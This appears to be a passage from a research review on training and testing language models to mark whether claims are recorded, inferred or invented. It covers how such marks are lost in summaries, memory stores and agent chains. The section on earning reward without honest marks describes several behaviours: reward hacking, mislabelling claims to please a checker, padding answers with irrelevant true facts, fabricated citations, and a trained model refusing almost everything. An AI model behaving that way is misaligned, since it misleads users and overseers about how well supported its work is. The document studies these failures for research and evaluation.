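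*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards instead. The model gives a numerical confidence for each sentence, and the reward is higher when these numbers match the consistency of its samples. The reward also includes accuracy and calibration, so the model can't do well just by giving consistent but wrong answers.

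The model must also predict what share of its own numbers will match. If *F*ₚ is the prediction and *F* the actual share, the program calculates

*Z* = 1 − (*F*ₚ − *F*)².

When an answer's numbers are more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the answer's advantage by 1 + *Z*. If three of four numbers match, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicted 0.75 and 1.75 when it predicted 0.25. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63 per cent over standard reinforcement learning.

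Predicting the accuracy of its own marks might also help a model mark the status of its claims. But consistency is easy to measure by sampling more answers, whereas a labeller has to supply the status marks for every training answer, and the model will learn the labeller's mistakes. The model may also have little evidence of whether it recalled or invented something, since models were poor at remembering which words they had produced.

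In a second part of the method, which is easier to reuse, another model turns the numbers into phrases suited to the reader, so developers can change the style without repeating the training. Similarly, a model could write plain status codes that separate software displays as words, brackets or colours.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite finished answers without retraining the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects the estimate using answers known to be right or wrong. It then looks up phrases that express the corrected level of confidence and uses a language model to work them into the answer. A similar editor could add status marks, but someone would have to check that it had not changed the claims themselves.

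Marks also need to mean the same thing from one task to another, and models' own hedging phrases often don't. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistent each of 13 models' answers were, on average, when the model used each phrase. For GPT-5, these averages differed from its actual consistency by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets.

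Most models seemed to rank their phrases similarly across tasks, but this was often because they separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A model trained to mark status could similarly separate marked claims from unmarked ones but mix up "inferred" and "gap-filled".

### How a model can earn reward without honest marks

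Training can increase a reward without producing the behaviour the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. GenProve's results show how this might happen with marks. Training on the tag reward alone raised F1 by nine points, but the wording of the answers moved much further from the reference. That reward did not penalize extra sentences, so the model may have written more of them.

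Training on the similarity reward alone made the answers less similar to the reference answers overall. The reward is an average over the sentences the model writes, so one safe sentence can score better than a full answer. Scores on METEOR, a measure that gives more weight to covering the reference, are consistent with this explanation. They fell from 59 to 25 without the tag reward, but only to 55 without the similarity reward.

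A model could also raise its tagging accuracy by quoting more and inferring less. Suppose it tags 90 per cent of quotations correctly but only 40 per cent of inferences. An answer with four quotations and one inference would average 80 per cent correct tags, and leaving out the inference would raise this to 90. The historian would get more accurate tags but lose the conclusion about Garrick's release. *R*ₚᵣₒᵥ guards against this by giving zero for a missing reference sentence, but this requires a reference answer.

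A model can earn more reward by labelling everything "inferred" if the checker is less likely to reject inferences. Suppose the checker accepts 70 per cent of the model's "recorded" labels but would accept 95 per cent of the same claims labelled "inferred". If a three-sentence answer is rewarded only when every label is accepted, switching all three labels to "inferred" raises the chance of reward from 0.7³, or 34 per cent, to 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

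A better reward would calculate F1 for each label and average the results. If 60 of 100 claims are recorded, 20 inferred and 20 gap-filled, a model that labels them all inferred gets an F1 of 0.33 for that label and zero for the others, an average of 0.11. The rule that the model must name a premise for every inference would also help.

Rewarding caution can also backfire. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be factual, and could not fully reproduce any of them. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when *p* is above two-thirds. In several of the paper's runs, the model ended up refusing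 almost everything. Giving a point for every "gap-filled" label could similarly teach a model to put that label on claims it should have looked up.

Models can also add claims that are easy to support but irrelevant. *FactGRPO*, another of the five methods, includes the reward *S* ÷ (1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.73, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, even though the share is the same. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies this method produced. This doesn't show that the reward caused them, since the other methods with long answers had rates at least as high, and the reproduction used only a tenth of the original training.

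The original experiments in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) are better evidence. In one version of the training, the model inflated its factual scores with true, general statements, and its answers won only 36.9 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's. When the researchers combined the reward for factual accuracy with one for relevance, it won 54.4 per cent. A reward for marks would need a similar addition, or a model could raise its score by surrounding Garrick's story with correctly marked but irrelevant facts about the gaol.

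Citations raise a related problem, because they make an answer look better supported to anyone who doesn't check them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models at different stages of training. Post-trained models, meaning those trained further after pretraining, fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7 per cent, against 4.8 per cent for the others. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the others. A simple program that scored answers only on surface features gave the post-trained models' answers the higher score 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

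Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. Fabrication did not rise most on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. The experiment also did not vary the reward during training. Still, developers have good reason to require raters to open the sources before rewarding "recorded" marks.

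The most direct remedy may be to keep the answer's text fixed and train only the marks. The model then can't improve its score by quoting more, leaving out inferences or adding irrelevant facts. It can still choose the wrong labels, but those errors will lower its average F1 across labels. This approach won't teach the model to write better-supported answers, so a developer might train the two skills separately. In either case, the developer should leave some checks out of the reward so that the model can't learn to satisfy them.

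### Suppressing what the model recalls

Another option is to have fewer recalled claims to mark. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities with numbered placeholders before pretraining. A person keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a different one in other documents, so the model can learn how sentences about prisons work without learning where Millbank Prison stood. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and any accompanying documents with placeholders, then restores the names in the answer.

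The method removed most factual recall. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, accuracy on one set of questions asked without documents fell from 33.8 to 3.7 per cent. When the questions came with the necessary context, the masked model scored 45.6 per cent, against 38.9 for an ordinary model of the same size.

Cohen and colleagues also let models trained on 10 billion tokens choose whether to search Wikipedia. On one set of questions, the masked model searched 56 per cent of the time and gave unsupported answers 13.2 per cent of the time. The ordinary model searched 41 per cent of the time, and 21.5 per cent of its answers were unsupported. The largest models had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned each one for the task, so the benefits may not carry over to large general-purpose systems.

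Such a model would have little to recall about Millbank Prison, but it could still invent Garrick's homecoming, because it could learn how stories about released prisoners usually end even if every name were a placeholder. Suppressing recall would therefore make the "recalled" label rarer without solving the harder problem of separating inferences from gap-filling.

It would also cause trouble for the historian. The software doesn't link different forms of a name, so if the register has "Thomas Garrick" and the roll has "T. Garrick", the model would probably receive them as two people. The model would also be less able to supply useful background, such as the typhus in England in 1847, unless someone gave it a book on the subject.

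Some developers want the opposite. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to rely on its own knowledge when retrieved text is wrong. When the retrieved text was wrong but the model could already answer the question without documents, the method improved accuracy by an average of 22.89 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieval. This training makes marks more important, because the reader may assume that the answer came from the document the model rejected.

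## Testing whether the marks are right

A model can write its marks in the correct format and still put "recorded" on something it made up. GenProve's scores could not reveal this error because its reference answers contained no gap-filled claims. To measure it, testers have to work out the status of each claim themselves and compare their labels with the model's:

1. Choose the documents, save a fixed copy and list the facts that a good answer should contain, all before the model writes anything.
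2. Split the answer into claims and note where each one appears in the text.
3. Remove the marks and have at least two people label every claim from the evidence, working separately.
4. Settle any disagreements, still without looking at the marks.
5. Compare the agreed labels with the model's marks.

If testers could add evidence afterwards, they might find a letter that confirms Thomas Garrick's homecoming and count a guess as a recorded claim. Hiding the marks matters because a tester who sees "recorded" beside a date may not search the register very hard. Tags and colours are easy to remove, but words are harder because "probably" in "Garrick probably went home" could be a mark or part of the claim. Testers need a rule for such cases.

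The testers also need an agreed list of reference works, so that they can separate recalled claims from gap-filled ones.

### A worked example

Suppose testers apply this procedure to 100 invented claims, using only three labels.

| Actual status | Marked recorded | Marked inferred | Marked gap-filled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 57 | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| Inferred | 8 | 16 | 1 | 25 |
| Gap-filled | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
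| Total | 74 | 21 | 5 | 100 |

The model marked 57 + 16 + 4 = 77 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 77 per cent. But it correctly marked only 4 of the 15 gap-filled claims, a recall of 27 per cent. Of the 74 claims it marked as recorded, 9 (12 per cent) have no source, and another 8 are inferences that no source states. F1 is 0.85 for recorded claims, 0.70 for inferred ones and 0.40 for gap-filled ones.

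Fifteen gap-filled claims are too few for a precise result. If the claims were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that recall would run from 8 to 55 per cent. Claims from the same answer often go wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testers should include many questions that the documents don't answer.

The 12 per cent figure also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose another set of questions produces 15 recorded claims, 25 inferred ones and 60 gap-filled ones, and the model confuses the labels at the same rates. It would mark about 58 claims as recorded, and 36 of those, or 62 per cent, would have no source. A model tested on well-documented prisoners could therefore mislead a historian who asks about obscure ones.

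### Weighting errors by harm

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some do more harm than others. If the model wrongly marks Garrick's date of entry as inferred, the historian wastes a few minutes checking it, but if it wrongly marks his homecoming as recorded, the historian may print it as fact.

Testers can give each kind of error a penalty. Suppose a gap-filled claim marked as recorded costs 10 points, any other error that overstates the support costs 3, and an error that understates it costs 1. The model in the table then scores 9 × 10 + 10 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 124, where lower is better. Compare a more cautious model on the same claims:

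| Actual status | Marked recorded | Marked inferred | Marked gap-filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| Inferred | 3 | 17 | 5 |
| Gap-filled | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The cautious model's accuracy is lower, at 74 per cent, but its penalty is only 51. The result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. If every other error adds 1 point, the cautious model has the lower total penalty whenever marking a gap-filled claim as recorded adds more than about 1.4.

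Other uses need different weights. A doctor might ignore a patient's recorded allergy if the model marked it as a guess, so understating the support could be worse than overstating it. Testers should choose the weights before they see the results, and publish the full table so that others can apply their own weights.

### Reports on two phones

In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps, but they tested whether claims had support, not whether marks were right. They gave Gemini, Llama and Qwen models evidence extracted from Android phones and told them to use nothing else. Each model wrote one report on a public dataset and one on an old LG phone belonging to one of the researchers.

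The researchers finalized the evidence before splitting the six reports into 612 claims. Of these, 494 received the same label in both rounds of labelling. Whoever decided the other 118 could not see the competing labels until afterwards.

| | Public dataset | LG phone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 416 | 8 |
| Unsupported | 125 | 38 |
| Contradicted | 3 | 1 |
| Overstated or incomplete | 3 | 1 |
| Not a factual claim | 0 | 17 |
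| Total | 547 | 65 |

Of the 612 claims, 163 were unsupported. The LG phone was a deliberate stress test, since the rules for that case allowed no reportable findings. The models still produced 48 factual claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. They often started from real technical records and claimed more than those records showed. A file with a timestamp, for example, does not show who used the phone or why.

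All three models included all 27 facts that the researchers had listed for the public dataset, but they differed in how many valid citations they gave. Gemini gave 168 of the 189 required and Qwen gave 145, while Llama gave none of the 135 it needed. Some invalid citations may have pointed to a real record in the wrong form, so Llama's lack of valid citations does not mean that it invented its evidence.

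The percentages may not apply to other models or cases. Llama had only 8 billion parameters, the Gemini model was a light version, and the researchers did all the labelling themselves. They also counted any interpretation that the evidence did not establish as "unsupported", so the label covers both weak inferences and inventions. To test whether a model's marks are right, someone would have to separate the two among those 163 claims.

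### Observed facts and stronger interpretations

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates what records establish from what an investigator infers from them. AI agents search computer logs for signs of a reconstructed cyberattack, then write a report that cites individual records. The report has separate fields for hypotheses and uncertainties. If an agent puts a guess among its formal claims, it counts as a formal claim even if the agent calls it "likely", so the test keeps confidence separate from evidential status.

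When the researchers read some of the reports closely, they found interpretations that went beyond the cited records:

| What the records establish | Stronger interpretation |
|---|---|
| A command on the machine requested data from an internal address. | An attacker tricked the server into making the request. |
| A program made two network connections 75 minutes apart. | The program made contact every ten minutes. |
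| Someone created a scheduled task. | The task later ran, or survived a restart. |

If testers checked only whether the cited records were real and relevant, all three interpretations would pass. Testers should also write down the most that each record can establish before they read the model's version.

They also need to judge records together. One log entry may show that process 412 created a file, and another that process 412 was a web server. Neither entry alone shows that the web server created the file. With complete logs, 70 per cent of the attack steps that the evidence could establish needed at least two records, and 63 per cent could be established by more than one set of records. An answer key that listed a single correct citation for each claim would therefore mark many good answers wrong.

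Counting citations isn't enough either. The rules required three connections at roughly even intervals to establish one kind of regular contact with an outside server, with the longer gap no more than twice the shorter. One report cited three connections whose gaps differed by a factor of four, although the agent had also found three that met the rule.

### What correct marks can miss

An answer can leave out important evidence even when every mark in it is right, as historians found with model-written transcriptions. Testing for such omissions requires checking the sources as well as the sentences in the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, distinguishes five conditions that can be hard to tell apart in a plain list of citations. The examples here are invented.

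| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The model presents a source as support for a claim. | It cites the register for Garrick's homecoming. |
| Supported | A judge finds that the source does support the claim. | The register supports his date of entry, whether or not the model cites it. |
| Omitted | The model had the source, but the source supports nothing in the answer. | The model had the infirmary book and left out what it records. |
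| Contradicted | Two statements cannot both be true. | The infirmary book places Garrick in the gaol in January 1848, but the answer has him free by then. |
| Invalidated | Later evidence of at least equal authority means that nobody should rely on the claim any more. | A note from the governor reveals that the January roll left out the infirmary. |

The governor's note removes the reason for inferring that Garrick was released, but it doesn't contradict his release, since he may have left anyway. A test that checks only for contradictions would miss that the inference has lost its support.

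A test for citations that don't support their claims could include a near match among the documents, such as another gaol's register that lists a different Thomas Garrick. The judges would have to read each cited passage, because checking that the source exists would not catch a citation to the wrong man.

Testers can check for omissions by counting how many important facts the available documents establish, how many the model's searches found evidence for, and how many its citations support. In *APTInvestBench*, eleven models found sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3 per cent of the attack steps that the logs could establish, but their formal citations supported only 25.0 per cent. These counts separate evidence a model never found, which calls for better searching, from evidence it found but left out, which calls for better reporting.

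Some of that loss is less serious than it looks. In one investigation, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for all 13 attack steps but cited enough for only 10. One of the missing records appeared in the report's description of a program, where a reader might have found it but the scoring did not count it.

A misleading selection of evidence is harder to detect because the evidence the reader sees is good and correctly marked. Suppose the odds that Garrick had left the gaol start at even. The model reports two independent records that each triple the odds, raising them to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. It omits a third record, the infirmary book, which divides the odds by twenty. With all three records, the odds are 9 to 20, a probability of 0.31. Testers could check for this by having one group of judges answer the main question from the marked answer and another from all the documents. A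 large difference between the groups' answers would suggest a misleading selection, even if every mark was right.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) found a gap of this kind in disaster reporting. It compared 261 model-written situation reports with 121 professional ones. Humanitarian organisations issue these reports during an emergency to describe needs, relief work and key figures. The models worked from a sample of one day's tweets. For Cyclone Idai (2019), one model judge scored how well the reports covered 15 expected topics. It gave the best group of model-written reports 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be chance.

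Across three disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. But 85 to 90 per cent of the figures in the machine reports also appeared in that day's tweets. A model could therefore have correctly marked most of its figures as recorded while leaving out most of the official ones.

Most of the missing figures were not in the tweets, so the models could not have copied them. A test should measure how much of the needed information was in the documents, or gaps in the documents will count as the model's errors. The tweets came from a small labelled sample, so the result does not show what the whole of Twitter contained.

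### Model judges

Labelling hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Kumar compared four model judges with his own labels for 100 items, which he assigned without seeing theirs. They agreed with him on 79 to 91 per cent of the items, above the project's threshold of 70. However, he had labelled 72 items "present", so a judge that always answered "present" would also have passed. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.7 on kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement.

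A judge can also be reliable on human writing but much less reliable on a model's. Kappa for GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.76 on the professional reports but 0.47 on the machine-written ones. Testers should check a judge on the kind of text it will judge.

Judges from the same family may share errors. Kumar correlated Gemini's general quality ratings with two sets of topic scores for the Idai reports. The correlation was 0.25 when Gemini had also given the topic scores and 0.17 when a judge from another family had. The difference is small, so it is only weak evidence of bias. The DeepSeek judge rated the professional reports above every group of reports by DeepSeek models, so it did not clearly favour its own family.

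The software's length limit may have mattered more. It cut off each report after 20,000 characters, which shortened more than half of the professional reports from the three main disasters. When Gemini judged 12 of these at full length, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine reports' lead on Cyclone Idai.

### Checking claims against their sources

A judge that relies on a model's own account of its work can reward a convincing but false one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that uses the underlying evidence to check whether an AI agent has met each requirement of a task, such as saving the correct total in a report. One model searches the agent's files and action log, then proposes claims and gives the location of the evidence for each. A program retrieves that evidence and, if the claim is exact,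 such as a stored value of $20,000, compares the two directly. If the claim involves interpretation, a separate model call checks it using only the claim and the retrieved passage. The system accepts a verdict only when the verified claims support it.

People had judged whether 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks were met. Sauron's F1 for finding the unmet ones was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in some tasks, including false reports of success, and paired each faulty task with a clean version.

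| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, shown only the agent's answer | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, also given the full log | 84% | 13% |

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. On a set of general-assistant logs with real errors, Sauron located 73 per cent of the errors, but got both the location and the type right for only 44 per cent. It still did better than the two other judges tested on those logs.

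The researchers also removed parts of Sauron to see which ones mattered. F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the log and by 0.03 without the separate check on interpretive claims. Sending exact claims to the model instead of comparing them mechanically made no difference, partly because such claims were rare in the test. Mechanical checks are still useful for marks because they give the same result every time and anyone can repeat them.

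Automatic checks work only if the program looks in the right place. Kumar's program counted an official figure as present if the same number appeared anywhere in the day's tweets. He checked 25 of these matches by hand, and 21 were coincidences. Sauron avoids this problem by comparing a value with one named field. A person or a model still has to judge whether the roll is good evidence of Garrick's release.

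When faults are rare, a large share of the claims flagged by even a very good judge are false alarms. Suppose a judge of marks caught 97 per cent of gap-filled claims and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others. If 150 of 1,000 claims were gap-filled, it would flag about 163, about 146 of them correctly. If only 10 were gap-filled, it would flag about 30, about 10 of them correctly. People can review the flagged claims, but they should also check a random sample of the claims the judge passed, to find faults it missed.

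## Keeping the marks when claims are summarised or passed on

A model can mark every claim correctly and the marks can still disappear before anyone relies on the answer. Suppose a chain of AI agents, each handing its text to the next, works on the life of Thomas Garrick:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | Garrick had probably left the gaol by January 1848, as the roll does not list him. He may have gone home. |
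| Summary | Garrick left the gaol in 1847 and may have gone home. |
| Memory note | Garrick: left gaol 1847, went home. |
| Draft chapter | In 1847 Garrick left the gaol and went home to his family. |

The summary drops "probably" and the reason for it. The memory note keeps only the conclusions, so the agent drafting the chapter has no sign that either one was uncertain.

If a mark has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hand-off, it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five. For 90 per cent of marks to survive all five, each hand-off would have to keep about 98 per cent. A later agent can't restore a lost mark without going back to the source to find out the claim's status. Asking the model that wrote the claim is little help, since models are poor at identifying which words they produced.

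### What rewriting does to a hedge

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and to rewrite them as newspaper reports. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the findings, depending on the model, and news rewriting changed 44 to 75 per cent. Three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two did both about equally often. When the models were told to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the average share of news rewrites that changed certainty fell from 64 to 42 per cent.

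Human raters agreed only weakly about which version sounded more certain, so the rates are only approximate. The study also measured certainty rather than evidential status, but evidential marks written in ordinary words are subject to the same rewriting.

Repeated paraphrasing removed fewer hedges than a constant rate of loss would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. If each paraphrase had independently affected 20 per cent of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67 per cent. In the scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. Some hedges apparently survive paraphrasing better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese videos lost mainly conversational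 hedges, so marks phrased like casual speech may be the easiest to lose.

### What memory systems store

Many agents save notes for later sessions, when the original conversation may no longer be available. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave ten rumours to mem0, a product that turns conversations into stored "facts". One rumour, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", became a statement that she had been promoted "around late July or early August 2026", although the rumour contained no date. Two of the ten rumours left no memory, and Kwon's checking program flagged five of the other eight. It also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced statements.

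How often this happens depends on the material. In conversations that Kwon had built around hearsay, 11 of 20 bad memories had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Only 2 of 29 bad memories made from business emails had lost one. Most of the other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. One was "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", which came from an email that only asked the two whether logistics could build a report. A memory system therefore has to mark its own guesses as well as keep the marks it receives.

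This can cause harm even when nobody plants a false rumour. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, fed mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, conversations that mentioned in passing that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that role, but the conversations did not mention the change. Both products stored her administrator role as plain fact. An agent controlling access then wrongly let her in in 11 of 16 decisions with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the conversations did mention the change, the agent never wrongly let her in.

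### Which forms survive compression

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the way a note expresses a claim's evidential status affects whether that status survives summarising. Kwon wrote 60 claims, gave each a source and a degree of certainty, and expressed the source and certainty in six forms. A model had to compress each claim, together with seven unrelated notes, into 25 words or, in a harder version, 12. A reader model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether it presented the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

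The table shows how often the qualification survived, with Garrick's homecoming as the example. Each percentage covers 360 trials.

| Form | Example | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Garrick went home (per a neighbour; rumour). | 14% | 41% |
| Brackets and padding | The same, followed by "Filed with the rest." | 15% | 31% |
| Separate lines | Garrick went home / from a neighbour / rumour | 21% | 43% |
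| No brackets | Garrick went home. Per a neighbour; rumour. | 21% | 54% |
| Full sentences | Garrick went home. This came from a neighbour. It is a rumour. | 34% | 54% |
| Labelled lines | Garrick went home / SOURCE: a neighbour / CERTAINTY: rumour | 30% | 56% |

Labelled lines scored about 15 points higher than brackets on both models. On Haiku, 37 claims did better with labels and 2 did better with brackets. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them, and found a similar difference of 16 points on Haiku. Padding the note did not help, so the labels' advantage does not come from added length. Full sentences did about as well as labels.

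Even the best form often failed, though many failures were harmless omissions. When Haiku was limited to 25 words, it stored 28 per cent of the bracketed claims as bare fact, compared with 11 per cent of the labelled ones.

The result applies to tight word limits, since Kwon found little effect at looser ones. Kwon wrote all the claims, and both models come from Anthropic. Labels also worked poorly when two sources disagreed, because a single SOURCE line has to hold both. A historian whose register and committal papers give different dates would need a separate entry for each.

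Labels are easy to add, since a developer only has to change the prompt that writes the notes. Repairing the notes afterwards used more tokens and helped less. In a pilot with ten sessions, a step that restored missing qualifications added 23.4 per cent to the input tokens and changed none of the final results. The model usually restored the qualifications in brackets, and compression removed them again.

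### Unsupported claims in a chain of agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, followed claims through a chain of five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none received new evidence.

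In one condition, agents passed on only text. In the other, they received and returned a structured record of the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its history. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used five different models in a fixed order. All were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A separate program compared the fifth agent's output with the original claim.

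| After five agents | Text only | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, one model throughout | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Same meaning, five different models | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Contradicts the original, five different models | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Average share of the text that is unsupported, five different models | 59% | 3% |

The record kept the claims from changing, which greatly helps anyone trying to trace them, but it did not make them better supported. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately, so it is unclear which part of the record helped. A model that has to return a claim in a separate field may simply copy it.

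At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, Mistral returned only 64.6 per cent of the records complete. At the fifth, Granite returned 99.93 per cent complete, but the test compared each record only with the one the agent had just received, so this does not mean that Granite restored what Mistral had lost. The other four agents together failed at most 0.4 per cent of the time, so about 64 per cent of these chains must have kept a complete record at every stage. That is close to the 59 per cent in the simple calculation, but here one agent caused nearly all the loss.

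Cao and Dou do not report the extra tokens or time used. Each agent had to read and rewrite the whole record, which took some of both, and the amount would grow with the number of claims. Software could avoid most of this work by storing the record and giving the agents only an identifier to pass on.

### Whether models act on the marks

A mark may arrive intact and still not affect the model that receives it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios to distinguish whether a model recognises a reliable source from whether it relies on that source. In one test, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swap the two track records, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the model's choices move towards the source that now has the better record.

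The table gives results for six of the 13 models, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| | Identifies the better source | Choices that move after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues do not treat either choice as correct, because the evidence does not settle the matter. But if nothing else favoured either report, it would always be better to choose the one from the source with the better record, and a model that followed this rule would score 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B could name the better source almost every time but did not use this information when choosing.

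They then tried to change this in three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. Repeating the relevant facts in prose just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record added little. Adding a written principle for weighing evidence raised the effect by a further 39 and 47 points, to about 65 in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the principle made that model more sensitive to whether reports had independent origins. A developer who sends labels to another model should therefore also send instructions for using them, and check that the instructions work on that model.

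Models respond to the difference between knowing something and hearing it, but only slightly. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the additional fact, such as the festival, with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the "Someone said that" wording moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less than the other wording. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement was 20 points instead of 25.

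Jhang points out that there is no agreed standard for how large this discount should be. But some of the change was clearly not a sensible discount. Doubt about a source is a reason to move the probability less, yet in OLMo-2 the share of updates that moved it in the wrong direction rose from 16 to 22 per cent when the fact was presented as a report.

A discount of a few points will seldom change a yes-or-no decision. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave five models differently worded versions of the false claim that Alice was an administrator, and counted how often they wrongly granted access. A flat statement led to wrong access 81 per cent of the time. Adding "a user states" left the rate at 79 to 81 per cent in four models and lowered it to 47 per cent in the fifth. The rate was 0 to 40 per cent with "probably" and 1 per cent or less with "recorded but never verified".

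An "unverified" tag on a flat statement was less dependable. In a similar test, it cut wrong access from 77 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini. Ordering the models to distrust the memory stopped the errors, but they then referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, they made every decision correctly.

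### Marks that look like evidence

Models can also give too much weight to signs of good evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source supported its figure for customer retention with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

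When the researchers asked the models to review this claim alone, they identified the flaw 95 to 100 per cent of the time. This overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also criticised every valid claim and rarely caught a subtler error in a marketing example. When the models combined the four sources into one estimate, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. In the retention example, five models questioned the interval in their written reasoning in only 12 to 29 per cent of cases, and often relied on the source anyway.

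Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces general suspicion rather than discernment, but this slightly understates how well Claude Opus 4.5 did. Their scale runs from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source). A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered Opus's score from 0.67 to 0.28 when the dissenting source's statistics were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Opus therefore did discriminate, though it also trusted good evidence less. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo trust both kinds of statistics more.

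A false "recorded" label could have the same effect as the impossible interval, especially if it comes with a page number. An agent that receives a page number should have a program open the page and look for the claim.

### Wording or attached data

Marks in the wording stay with a sentence when it is copied into an email or a printed book, and people can read them without special software. But a program can't reliably tell when they have been removed. In Kwon's tests on text by other authors, searching for a list of words found 94 per cent of negations but only 66 per cent of hedges and 49 per cent of attributions, because there are so many ways to express doubt or credit a source. A language model did better in a smaller sample, but still found only 79 per cent of the hedges and 60 per cent of the attributions.

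When marks are stored as attached data, as in Pramāṇa's typed claims, a program can detect an empty field and either refuse the hand-off or restore the missing mark. Such checks make a large difference over several hand-offs. If each hand-off loses one mark in ten and a check restores half of those, 77 per cent of the marks (0.95⁵) survive five hand-offs, compared with 95 per cent if the check restores nine in ten.

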